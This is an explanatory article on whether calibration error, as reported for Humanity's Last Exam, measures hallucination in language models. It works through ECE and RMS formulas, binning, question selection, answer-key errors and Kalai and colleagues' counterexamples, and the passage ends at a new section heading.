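# Calibration error as a measure of hallucination in language models

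## Confidence, calibration error and false answers

A large language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns in its training data. People use these models to answer questions, and some of the answers are false. False answers are usually as fluent as true ones, so a reader who does not already know the subject has little basis for telling them apart. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations and want to measure how prone a given model is to producing them.

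Calibration error is one candidate measure of hallucination. On a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers, the model gives each answer along with a percentage for how likely it is to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between those percentages and the share of answers that are right. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported it for eight models in *Humanity's Last Exam* and described the high values they found as "indicative of hallucination". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) replied in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that calibration error is not a proper measure of hallucination.

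Hallucination here means a plausible false statement that a model gives as an answer. Phan and colleagues use "confabulation" as a synonym, while others reserve that word for false answers that change arbitrarily when someone asks the question again. The definition of hallucination is disputed. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", which leaves it unclear whether a false answer given with 10% confidence counts.

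### How a benchmark obtains a confidence

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI ran the project. The questions range from category theory to the anatomy of hummingbirds, and each has a short answer that a grader can check. To make the exam hard, the organisers tried every submission on the leading models of the time and let through only those that the models failed or, with multiple choice, mostly failed.

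The model receives the same instructions with every question. Its response must contain an explanation, then an answer, then "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a version of the prompt that labels the answer field "Exact Answer". A second language model, the judge, extracts the final answer and the percentage from the response and compares the answer with the correct one.

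The percentage is the model's stated confidence. The model generates it as text, like the rest of the response, and nothing in the procedure ties it to any probability inside the model. It describes an answer the model has already chosen, so changing the percentage would not change the answer. To get a baseline, Han and colleagues replaced each model's percentages with random numbers from 0 to 100 and left the answers alone. The calibration error of o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, fell from 83% to 45%, even though its answers, and therefore its accuracy of 8.0%, were unchanged.

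### What calibration means

In 1982, the statistician Dawid illustrated calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* with a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and the same agreement holds at every other percentage. A graph of observed frequency against forecast probability then follows the diagonal.

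Calibration is therefore a property of a record of forecasts, and one dry day after a 30% forecast does not show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Calibration also requires little skill. As Dawid pointed out, a forecaster who announced the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated without ever distinguishing a wet day from a dry one.

For a language model, "it rained" becomes "the answer was right". Of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% should be right. There is one difference from the weather that matters later on. A forecaster does not make the rain, whereas a language model produces both the answer and the estimate of its chances, and calibration concerns only how well the two agree. (Kalai and colleagues also use the word for a match between a model's probabilities for texts and its training data, which involves no stated confidence at all.)

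### Two formulas and twenty answers

In a real test, only a few answers may share exactly the same percentage, too few to give a meaningful accuracy. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins, groups with similar confidence, and compare averages bin by bin. Write $n$ for the number of answers and $|B_m|$ for the number in bin $m$, out of $M$ bins. Let $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ be the share of answers in that bin that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is then

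$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used this as their main measure for networks that classify images and documents. Confidence there was the probability that the network computed for its chosen label, but the formula works just as well for a percentage that a language model writes out.

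HLE reports a close relative, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end. *AugMix* (2019), another paper on image classifiers, has it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}.$$

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, which gives large gaps extra weight. With the same bins, it is never smaller than the expected calibration error (ECE), as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes.

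Now imagine a model that answers 20 questions, with the following results in three bins.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 5 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 0 points |
| 34–66% | 5 | 60% | 4 | 80% | 20 points |
| 67–100% | 10 | 90% | 5 | 50% | 40 points |

The lowest bin is perfectly calibrated. Confidence is too low in the middle bin and far too high in the top one, where half the answers are false. Both formulas ignore the direction of a gap and look only at its size. In percentage points,

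$$\mathrm{ECE} = \tfrac{5}{20}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{5}{20}\cdot 20 + \tfrac{10}{20}\cdot 40 = 0 + 5 + 20 = 25,$$

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\tfrac{5}{20}\cdot 0^2 + \tfrac{5}{20}\cdot 20^2 + \tfrac{10}{20}\cdot 40^2} = \sqrt{900} = 30.$$

### The choice of bins

These results depend on where the bins begin and end. Merging the upper two bins gives one bin, from 34% to 100%, that holds 15 answers with an average confidence of 80%, of which 9 (60%) are right. The gap is 20 points, so the ECE falls from 25 to 15 and the RMS figure from 30 to about 17. Both figures fall, although the answers and their confidence percentages are the same, because the underconfidence in the middle bin now cancels part of the overconfidence in the top bin.

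*Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, apart from sampling noise, binning can hide miscalibration but never add any. Narrower bins hide less, but each holds fewer answers, so chance alone can produce gaps between confidence and accuracy. The binned estimate from a finite test can therefore be too high or too low, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). There is no standard way to choose the bins. Many papers use 15 bins of equal width, while *AugMix* sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin, which would make 25 bins for HLE.

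Without bins, calibration error can change sharply when a model's confidence barely changes. A model that gives every answer 50% confidence and is right half the time has a calibration error of zero. If each percentage shifts by a different tiny amount, every answer becomes its own group, with an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, and the error rises to about 50 points. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example of this kind, and *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) identifies such jumps as an obstacle to estimating ECE from finite samples.

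Recent work replaces bins with smoothing. The smooth ECE of Błasiok and Nakkiran, which *V-ECE* (2026) compares with several binned versions, takes the difference between each answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and its confidence. It then spreads that difference over neighbouring confidence levels with a bell-shaped weighting, so answers at 49.9% and 50.1% count together. Smoothing can still involve an arbitrary setting, since many such estimators replace the choice of bins with a choice of how widely to smooth, as *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) points out.

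How much the choice of formula and bins matters depends on the model. On HLE, o1 had an average confidence of 93% and an accuracy of 8%, so its calibration error is at least about 85 points by either formula, however the answers are grouped. Han and colleagues published a figure of 83%, slightly below that minimum, so their calculation presumably differs from the textbook formula in some detail. For a model with smaller gaps between confidence and accuracy, in both directions, like the imaginary one above, the result can depend considerably on the choice of bins.

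### Accuracy, false answers and abstention

The same 20 answers give two simpler measures. Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions, here 10 out of 20, or 50%. The false-answer rate is the number of false answers divided by the number of questions, which is also 50%. If the model answers every question, the two add up to 100%.

That stops being true once a model abstains, or declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". If the model abstains on the five questions in its lowest bin, it loses one right answer and avoids four false ones, so its accuracy falls to 45% and its false-answer rate to 30%. But the calibration error of the remaining 15 answers is higher, because the five it skipped were the well-calibrated ones. If the model instead abstained on its ten most confident answers, it would also give fewer false answers, but its calibration error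 would fall.

| | Answers everything | Abstains on the lowest bin | Abstains on the top bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| False answers | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% | 25% |
| False-answer rate | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| ECE, answers only | 25 points | 33 points | 10 points |
| RMS, answers only | 30 points | 35 points | 14 points |

The two bottom rows leave abstentions out of the calculation, but HLE's procedure includes them. Its answer format has no field for abstaining, and, as Kalai and colleagues observe, its accuracy score gives no credit for "I don't know". HLE instructs its judge model to mark any response that doesn't match the correct answer as wrong, and to enter a confidence of 100% when the response contains none. Taken literally, these instructions turn a bare "I don't know" into a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Five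 such responses would join the top bin of the example, raising its average confidence to 93% and lowering its accuracy to 33%. The ECE would be 50 points, twice what it was when the model answered everything, even though the model now gives four fewer false answers. If the model had written "I don't know" with a confidence of 0% each time, the ECE would have stayed at 25 points.

In real tests as well, a model's accuracy does not determine how good its confidence estimates are. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of its answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. This evidence is indirect because the Brier score reflects more than calibration. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports calibration error itself. After its September 2026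 update, it listed two models with calibration errors of 20% and 51%, although their accuracy was nearly equal, at 46.5% and 46.4%.

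## The case for reading calibration error as a sign of hallucination

Humanity's Last Exam argues that if a model gets more than nine in ten of the exam's questions wrong, its confidence should be low, because a model that doesn't know an answer can still report that it is guessing. The first models tested reported high confidence instead. OpenAI's o1 gave about 2,300 false answers to the 2,500 questions, and a reader who trusted the confidence it reported would have believed most of them. Giving false answers with high confidence is close to what people ordinarily mean by hallucination.

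### How the organisers built the exam

In January 2026, *Nature* published the full account of the exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors. The contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes. About 41% of the questions are on mathematics, and 24% are multiple choice.

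The organisers automatically tested each question on several models before sending it to human reviewers. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for questions with images, and added o1-mini and o1-preview for text questions. A free-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, from which organisers and experts chose the public exam and a private set.

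The organisers then tested models on the finished exam. Four of the five in the first group had already served in the check.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |

These are historical figures, and later models do much better. But they are the results that Phan and colleagues read as a sign of hallucination. On its leaderboard for the exam, Scale AI went further and described calibration errors above 80%, paired with accuracy below 10%, as "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination" in every model it had measured. (DeepSeek R1, at 73%, misses that threshold in the figures above.)

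In the calibration paragraph of the *Nature* article, the organisers wrote that models often give wrong answers with high confidence, "failing to recognize when questions exceed their capabilities". The paragraph does not mention hallucination. Its claim is more modest and easier to check against the numbers.

### What accuracy and calibration error imply together

Call a model's average confidence $\bar c$ and its accuracy $a$. In each bin $m$, let $g_m$ be confidence minus accuracy, so that a positive $g_m$ means overconfidence. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is simply $\bar c - a$. The RMS calibration error then splits into two parts:

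$$\mathrm{RMS}^2 = (\bar c - a)^2 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(g_m - (\bar c - a)\bigr)^2.$$

The sum on the right measures how much the gap varies from bin to bin. If a model reports nearly the same confidence for every answer, the bins differ only by chance and the sum is tiny. With 8% accuracy and 100 answers in each bin, chance adds less than a tenth of a point to a gap of 85. For an overconfident model of this kind,

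$$\text{calibration error} \approx \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

The figures that Han and colleagues published for four OpenAI models allow a comparison.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 8.0% | 85 points | 83% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 96% | 13.4% | 83 points | 80% |
| o4-mini | 77% | 18.1% | 59 points | 57% |
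| o3 | 55% | 20.3% | 35 points | 34% |

The approximation comes within three points every time, although it shouldn't for o3. Because o3's confidence ranged almost evenly from 0% to 100% with no strong relation to accuracy, the textbook formula should give about 45%. This mismatch and o1's 83% both suggest that HLE's scoring departs from the formula somewhere. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows HLE's official code in its calculation, with an exponent of 2 and a parameter of 100. The paper calls the 100 a smoothing parameter, but it matches the 100 answers per bin in *AugMix*. Skipping one of 25 such bins, while still dividing by all 2,500 answers, would lower o1's 85% to 83%. It would not bring o3 down to 34%, so it is at best part of the explanation.

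For o1, in any case, average confidence and accuracy are enough to show that it gave many confident false answers. Let $p$ be the share of all its answers that were false and had more than 50% confidence. The right answers can contribute at most 0.08 to the average confidence of 0.93. The answers counted in $p$ contribute at most $p$, and the remaining false answers at most half their share. So

$$0.93 \le 0.08 + p + 0.5\,(0.92 - p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \ge 0.78.$$

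At least 78% of o1's answers, nearly 2,000 of them, were therefore false answers that the model rated as more likely right than wrong.

What if only accuracy and calibration error are available, as on the leaderboard? In an overconfident bin the squared gap cannot exceed the bin's average confidence (as a fraction of 1), and in an underconfident bin it cannot exceed the bin's accuracy. Adding up over the bins gives $\mathrm{RMS}^2 \le \bar c + a$, or

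$$\bar c \ge \mathrm{RMS}^2 - a.$$

With a calibration error above 80% and an accuracy below 10%, average confidence must be above $0.64 - 0.10 = 0.54$. This is a lower bound, and o1's actual average was far higher. The bound is this high because a model can be underconfident only about right answers, and here there are hardly any.

High calibration error doesn't imply hallucination unless accuracy is also considered. A model that is right 93% of the time and always reports 10% confidence also has a calibration error of 83%, but it gives very few false answers and none confidently. Kalai and colleagues object because calibration error alone cannot distinguish such a model from an overconfident one. The leaderboard's wording partly answers this objection because it cites high calibration error together with low accuracy.

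The argument also assumes that the models answered the questions, since HLE's scoring can count a bare refusal as a confident mistake. The exam's main results table doesn't report how many refusals there were. But for o1, refusals would have to be very common to change the conclusion.

### Questions chosen because models failed them

The organisers acknowledged that the low accuracy was "partially by design", because they had tried to remove questions that existing models could answer. The same selection raises calibration error, and can do so even when a model's confidence is reasonable.

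A model that gave all 70,000 submissions 81% confidence and got 81% of them right would be perfectly calibrated on them. It would also miss about 13,000 questions, roughly the number that passed HLE's check. On an exam made up of only the questions it missed, its accuracy would be 0% and its calibration error 81%. The model would meet the leaderboard's description of "strong evidence" without being overconfident about the submissions as a whole.

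Selection alone seems unable to explain o1's average confidence of 93% on HLE. A calibrated model could average at most about 81% on those 13,000 questions. If a calibrated model had given every submission 93%, only 7% of its answers would have been false, which is 4,900 questions, far fewer than 13,000. This comparison is rough because it treats every logged attempt as a separate question that o1 got either right or wrong, and assumes that the human reviewers did not favour questions on which o1 was especially confident.

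Even so, selection could account for much of the error. On GSM8K, a set of simple maths problems, Han and colleagues found that o1 reported 100% confidence and got 96.4% right, for a calibration error of 4%. Its confidence was only seven points higher than on HLE, while its accuracy was 88 points higher, so almost all the difference between its calibration errors of 4% on GSM8K and 83% on HLE came from the questions.

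Results are mixed for models that were not used in the check. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest calibration error of the first five models, as expected if selection had inflated the errors of the other four. But Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the exam, had an accuracy of 7.8% and a calibration error of 75%. By the approximation above, its average confidence was about 83%. It evidently got many of the same questions wrong as the older models, and its confidence was not correspondingly low.

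In HLE's defense, its questions look hard. A model asked how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports has some reason to doubt its answer, even if it cannot know that other models failed the question. And o1's confident false answers on the exam are false however the questions were selected. But because the questions were chosen because models failed them, HLE overstates how often o1 would be confidently wrong on questions not chosen that way.

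### Errors in the answer key

If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly with 95% confidence is scored as overconfident. HLE's procedure was prone to this error because reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full, and the automatic check favoured questions with wrong official answers, since a model that answered one correctly was counted as having failed it. If 5% of the 70,000 submissions had wrong answers and all of them passed the check, these 3,500 questions would make up 27% of the 13,000 that went to reviewers.

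Estimates of the share of wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam vary. After two audits of 200 questions each, with corrections along the way, the organisers put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public exam. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For a subset in biology, chemistry and health, the organisers estimated about 18%. They noted that this would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, so part of the dispute is about how many experts have to disagree.

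Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed the whole exam, confirming 668 questions, revising 1,143 and marking 689 as uncertain. Some revisions affected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, but others changed the official answer. One question concerned a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", because of small numerical differences between hardware routines, but the correct answer is exactly 1.

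They then compared models on the original and corrected versions of the text questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original → corrected | Calibration error, original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 56% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 40% → 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 45% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 55% → 46% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 66% → 57% |
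| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 56% → 46% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 73% → 63% |

In every row, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, as the approximation predicts if confidence stays the same. Average confidence on the full set barely changed. The effect was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer needed correcting. Errors in the exam had caused much of GPT-5.2's apparent overconfidence on those questions, since correcting the errors raised its accuracy from 14% to 52% and lowered its calibration error from 63% to 28%.

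The models were also somewhat sensitive to faulty questions. When the wording itself was wrong, their average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after it was corrected.

These corrections may be somewhat generous to the models. Zhai and colleagues used language models to flag suspicious answers and propose corrections, and although human experts made the final decisions, the process could favour answers on which models agree. Alibaba also develops Qwen, one of the models in the comparison, but Qwen's gain is similar to the other models' gains. The organisers have continued to correct the exam in a separate version called HLE-Rolling. Its September 2026 release also replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a change in a model's score there reflects the new questions as well as the corrected answer key.

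Errors in the answer key cannot explain most of the calibration error in the first results. If the 29% figure from biology and chemistry applied to the whole exam, and o1 had answered every affected question correctly, its accuracy would rise from 8% to 37%. Its average confidence was 93%, so a gap of 56 points would remain.

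## The two counterexamples

The evidence that o1 gave confident false answers on HLE came from its accuracy and average confidence together. Kalai and colleagues ask what calibration error shows on its own. They make their objection in a few lines of an appendix that reviews how ten influential evaluations score a model that admits uncertainty. Only one of the ten gave any credit for doing so, and HLE gave none. But HLE also published calibration errors, which were above 70% for most models at the time.

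Kalai and colleagues grant that these figures may be "loosely" a sign of hallucination, but argue that they measure the quality of post-hoc confidence, the percentage a model attaches to an answer it has already chosen. They use two hypothetical models to argue that this cannot serve as a measure of hallucination.

### Always wrong and always right

Model A gives a false answer to every question and reports 0% confidence each time. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so its calibration error is zero. Model B also reports 0% confidence each time, but all its answers are true, so its calibration error is 100%, the maximum.

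Each model reports the same confidence throughout, so all $n$ of its answers fall into a single bin. The formula for ECE then has only one term:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_A = \frac{n}{n}\,|0 - 0| = 0, \qquad \mathrm{ECE}_B = \frac{n}{n}\,|1 - 0| = 1 = 100\%.$$

The RMS version gives the same two values, and so does any choice of bins. For example, if HLE's 2,500 answers go into 25 bins of 100, every bin has a gap of 0 points for Model A and 100 points for Model B.

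A ranking by calibration error would therefore put Model A first and Model B last, while a ranking by false answers would do the opposite.

One problem is that calibration error ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) notes for ECE. Model B's error is all underconfidence, which seems an odd thing to penalize in a measure of hallucination. A modified formula could count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Model B would then score 0, which fits its lack of false answers. But Model A would also score 0 because it isn't overconfident, so the change would resolve only the Model B counterexample.

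Replacing calibration error with the Brier score doesn't help. The squared difference between confidence and outcome is 0 for every answer from Model A, the best possible score, and 1 for every answer from Model B, the worst.

### Any false-answer rate with any calibration error

Kalai and colleagues give only these two models as counterexamples. A short derivation that isn't in their paper shows that the same is true everywhere between the two extremes.

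Take a model that answers every question, and let $h$ be its false-answer rate. Pick any number $c$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives each false answer confidence $c$ and each true answer confidence $1-c$. Among the false answers, accuracy is 0 and confidence is $c$, so the gap is $c$. Among the true answers, accuracy is 1 and confidence is $1-c$, so the gap is again $c$. As long as the two groups fall into separate bins,

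$$\mathrm{ECE} = h\,c + (1-h)\,c = c, \qquad \mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{h\,c^2 + (1-h)\,c^2} = c.$$

The calibration error here does not depend on the false-answer rate. With $c = 20\%$, a model that gives 5 false answers in 100 and a model that gives 95 both have a calibration error of 20%.

On a plot of false-answer rate against calibration error, models A and B are at opposite corners.

| | Calibration error 0% | Calibration error 100% |
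|---|---|---|
| False-answer rate 100% | Model A: false answers at 0% confidence | False answers at 100% confidence |
| False-answer rate 0% | True answers at 100% confidence | Model B: true answers at 0% confidence |

In the two remaining cases, calibration error and the rate of false answers agree. A model that is always certain and always wrong does badly on both measures, and a model that is always certain and always right does well on both. The two measures are equal for any model that answers every question with 100% confidence, so someone who considers only confident-sounding models will expect them to rise and fall together.

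The derivation has a gap at $c = 50\%$, where true and false answers have the same confidence, so they share a bin and their errors partly cancel. If half the answers are false, 50% confidence is exactly right and the calibration error drops to 0. Choosing 49% or 51% avoids the problem if the bins are very narrow, but with 15 bins of equal width, the middle bin runs from about 46.7% to 53.3%, and any $c$ in that range has the same problem. The whole square is still available, because a model can reach a calibration error of 50% by using $c = 20\%$ on some questions and $c = 90\%$ on the rest. Its overall error then lies between the errors for those two values, and the mix of questions determines where.

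*AugMix* uses bins of 100 answers, which causes a smaller complication because one bin can contain the last answers from one group and the first from the other. With 2,500 answers, this lowers the RMS figure by at most about 2% of its value, for instance from 80% to 78%.

A more serious complaint is that the construction asks for something strange. To give its false answers one confidence and its true answers another, a model would have to be able to tell them apart. Much of the square needs no such ability, however. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $k$, with no idea which answers are right. Its accuracy is $1-h$, so

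$$\text{calibration error} = |k - (1-h)|.$$

As $k$ goes from 0 to 1, the calibration error takes every value from 0 to the larger of $h$ and $1-h$. A model with 70% false answers can have any calibration error from 0% to 70%, and a model with 50% false answers can have any from 0% to 50%. Over all false-answer rates, these models fill three quarters of the square. The remaining quarter requires models that give higher confidence to their false answers than to their correct ones.

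A model can have zero calibration error at any false-answer rate if it reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, just as Dawid's forecaster gives the long-run frequency of rain as every day's forecast. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022), a paper on question answering, criticises ECE for this, because giving every answer the same confidence does little to help someone decide which answers to trust.

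### Warning users or withholding the answer

Model A labels every false answer with 0% confidence, so a careful reader would not believe any of them. Some would therefore say that it doesn't hallucinate at all, though that depends on the definition of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues write that post-hoc confidence can be useful, but that in many applications it may be better to withhold such answers than to show them to users, particularly users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

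Experiments on people who work with AI advice give this partial support. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also reports that hedging, or tentative wording, made users less confident and less likely to accept both right and wrong answers, without making them more accurate.

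*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) discusses a randomised experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. The paper cites this as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more easily than their behaviour.

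Some forms of warning also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments increased users' overall agreement with the AI. Showing uncertainty for the whole output, which is closer to HLE's single percentage, lowered users' confidence in their own final answers.

Withholding is still not the better choice in general, because advice in such experiments is sometimes right, and so are a real model's low-confidence answers. If a calibrated model withholds every answer it rates at 20%, it loses one right answer for every four false ones. A programmer who can test a suggested fix in seconds may want to see those answers, but someone asking about the dose of a drug probably shouldn't see them. Withholding Model A's answers loses nothing, because they are all false.

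### A model that never answers

Suppose Model A now replaces every false answer with "I don't know" and still reports 0% confidence. Its false-answer rate falls from 100% to 0%.

Neither published HLE score would change. The judge model counts "I don't know" as wrong, so accuracy stays at 0%, and calibration error also stays at 0% because the stated confidence is 0%. If the model leaves out its confidence, the judge records it as 100%, and calibration error rises to the maximum even though the model has given no false answers.

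| Response to every question | Accuracy | Calibration error | False-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer, 0% confidence | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| "I don't know", 0% confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| False answer, 100% confidence | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| "I don't know", no percentage | 0% | 100% | 0% |

This case raises a problem that Models A and B do not. The HLE leaderboard reports accuracy alongside calibration error, and accuracy is enough to distinguish Model A from Model B. But the two scores together cannot distinguish a model that is always wrong from a model that always declines to answer.

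The same substitution works one answer at a time. Replacing some of any model's false answers with "I don't know", while keeping the percentages beside them, changes neither accuracy nor calibration error under HLE's rules. For a model with accuracy $a$, the two scores are therefore compatible with any false-answer rate from 0 to $1-a$. After the September 2026 update, the most accurate model on the leaderboard of Phan and colleagues had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Those figures alone allow any false-answer rate from 0 to 45.2%.

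If a model answers every question, this uncertainty disappears, and accuracy alone shows how often the model is wrong. Calibration error is not needed for that, but it can add information about the confidence that came with the answers.

The substitution sometimes requires a model to write "I don't know" beside a high percentage. This is plausible, because Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, found that percentages after abstentions are unreliable. They told models to report 0 after declining to answer, and the models did so between 6.9% and 79.6% of the time. One difficulty is that the percentage has no clear meaning after an abstention, since there is no answer that could be right. A model that writes "I don't know" and "95%" could be reporting how sure it is that it doesn't know.

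For this reason Şenol and colleagues leave abstentions out of their calibration score and count them separately. Their 3,000 questions concern things a model is unlikely to know, such as invented entities, events after its training data ends, obscure facts, and values missing from a document it has just received. They sort the responses into abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified right answers and unqualified false ones, and ask for a confidence afterwards. One of their scores is the share of responses that are not unqualified falsehoods:

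$$1 - \frac{\text{unqualified false answers}}{\text{all scored responses}}.$$

A model that always abstained would score 1. Model A would score 0 if it stated its false answers plainly, even if it gave each a 0% chance of being true when asked, because the label does not depend on that percentage. Leaving out abstentions removes the false tie between the two models, because the always-abstaining model then has no answers from which to calculate a calibration error. Model A's calibration error is still 0, and the count of false answers distinguishes the two models.

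### Imaginary models and real ones

No real model behaves like A or B. A model that could detect that all its answers were false could usually do something better than give them, and it is hard to see how training would produce a model that is always right but always reports 0% confidence. A sceptic might conclude that the counterexamples are a technicality.

The two counterexamples refute the claim that calibration error measures hallucination, but not the weaker claim that the two are loosely connected. A measure of hallucination would have to give a higher value to a model that hallucinates more, so one pair of models in the wrong order is enough to refute the stronger claim, even if nobody has built them. How often real models come out in the wrong order, and by how much, is an empirical question that can't be answered with hypothetical models. Phan and colleagues use the word "indicative",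 which allows for exceptions, and Kalai and colleagues accept a loose connection, so the two papers are closer on this point than the phrase "not a proper hallucination metric" suggests.

The reversal also occurs in much milder cases. If one model gives 90% false answers, with 10% confidence in each answer, and another gives 10% false answers, with 60% confidence in each, their calibration errors are 0% and 30%, so the model with nine times as many false answers has the better score. The *AugMix* paper on image classifiers, co-written by Dan Hendrycks of the HLE team, mentions a classifier much like the first model. It guesses at random and spreads its probability almost evenly over the labels, which makes it approximately calibrated. With ten equally common labels, it would be wrong nine times in ten. Scale AI found an accurate model with poor calibration on the simple maths problems of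 GSM8K, where o3 was about as accurate as three other models, at 96–97%, but had a calibration error of 24%, compared with their 3–4%.

The counterexamples also matter because any correlation between calibration error and false answers in today's models might not last once developers try to lower calibration error. The easiest way to lower it is to adjust the percentages without changing the answers. *Re-Examining Calibration* criticises temperature scaling, a standard technique, on these grounds. Temperature scaling rescales a model's probabilities with a single constant, which can bring average confidence into line with accuracy without making right and wrong answers easier to tell apart.

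If o1 had stated 8% confidence in each of its answers on HLE, its calibration error would have been close to zero instead of 83%, but it would still have given about 2,300 false answers. Readers would have been warned that each answer was probably wrong. Whether that counts as less hallucination depends on how hallucination is defined.

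## Whether a false answer given with low confidence is a hallucination

Kalai and colleagues' first counterexample depends on counting every answer from Model A as a hallucination. If a false answer given with 0% confidence is not a hallucination, Model A never hallucinates, and its calibration error of zero is the right score. Researchers define hallucination in at least four ways, and whether Model A hallucinates depends on the definition.

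### Plausible falsehoods and confident errors

Kalai and colleagues (2025) define a hallucination as "a plausible falsehood", without any condition on the model's confidence. In their theory, they sort responses into right answers, errors and "I don't know". They admit that these categories are incomplete, since a model can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. But they note that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

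The paper's wording is inconsistent, however. It opens with "overconfident, plausible falsehoods", but a false answer given with 0% confidence is not overconfident. The counterexample works only with the broader definition.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define a hallucination as a confident error, or "incorrect information delivered without appropriate qualification". They treat a suitably hedged error as "a hypothesis offered for consideration" rather than a hallucination.

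Yona and colleagues have a practical reason for not counting hedged errors as hallucinations. Suppose a model has 100 answers, each with a 60% chance of being right, and cannot tell which are right. If every false answer is a hallucination, the model can avoid the roughly 40 false ones only by withholding all 100, including the about 60 right ones. If hedged errors don't count, it can give all 100 with a warning that each may be wrong. They compare this to a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis that still needs testing.

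The difficulty is deciding how much hedging keeps a false answer from counting as a hallucination. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 10 are false. If "90% sure" is not enough hedging, the model has 10 hallucinations and a calibration error of zero, so calibration error fails to measure hallucination under this definition too. If it is enough, a model could avoid almost all hallucinations by never claiming certainty.

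### False answers that change when the question is repeated

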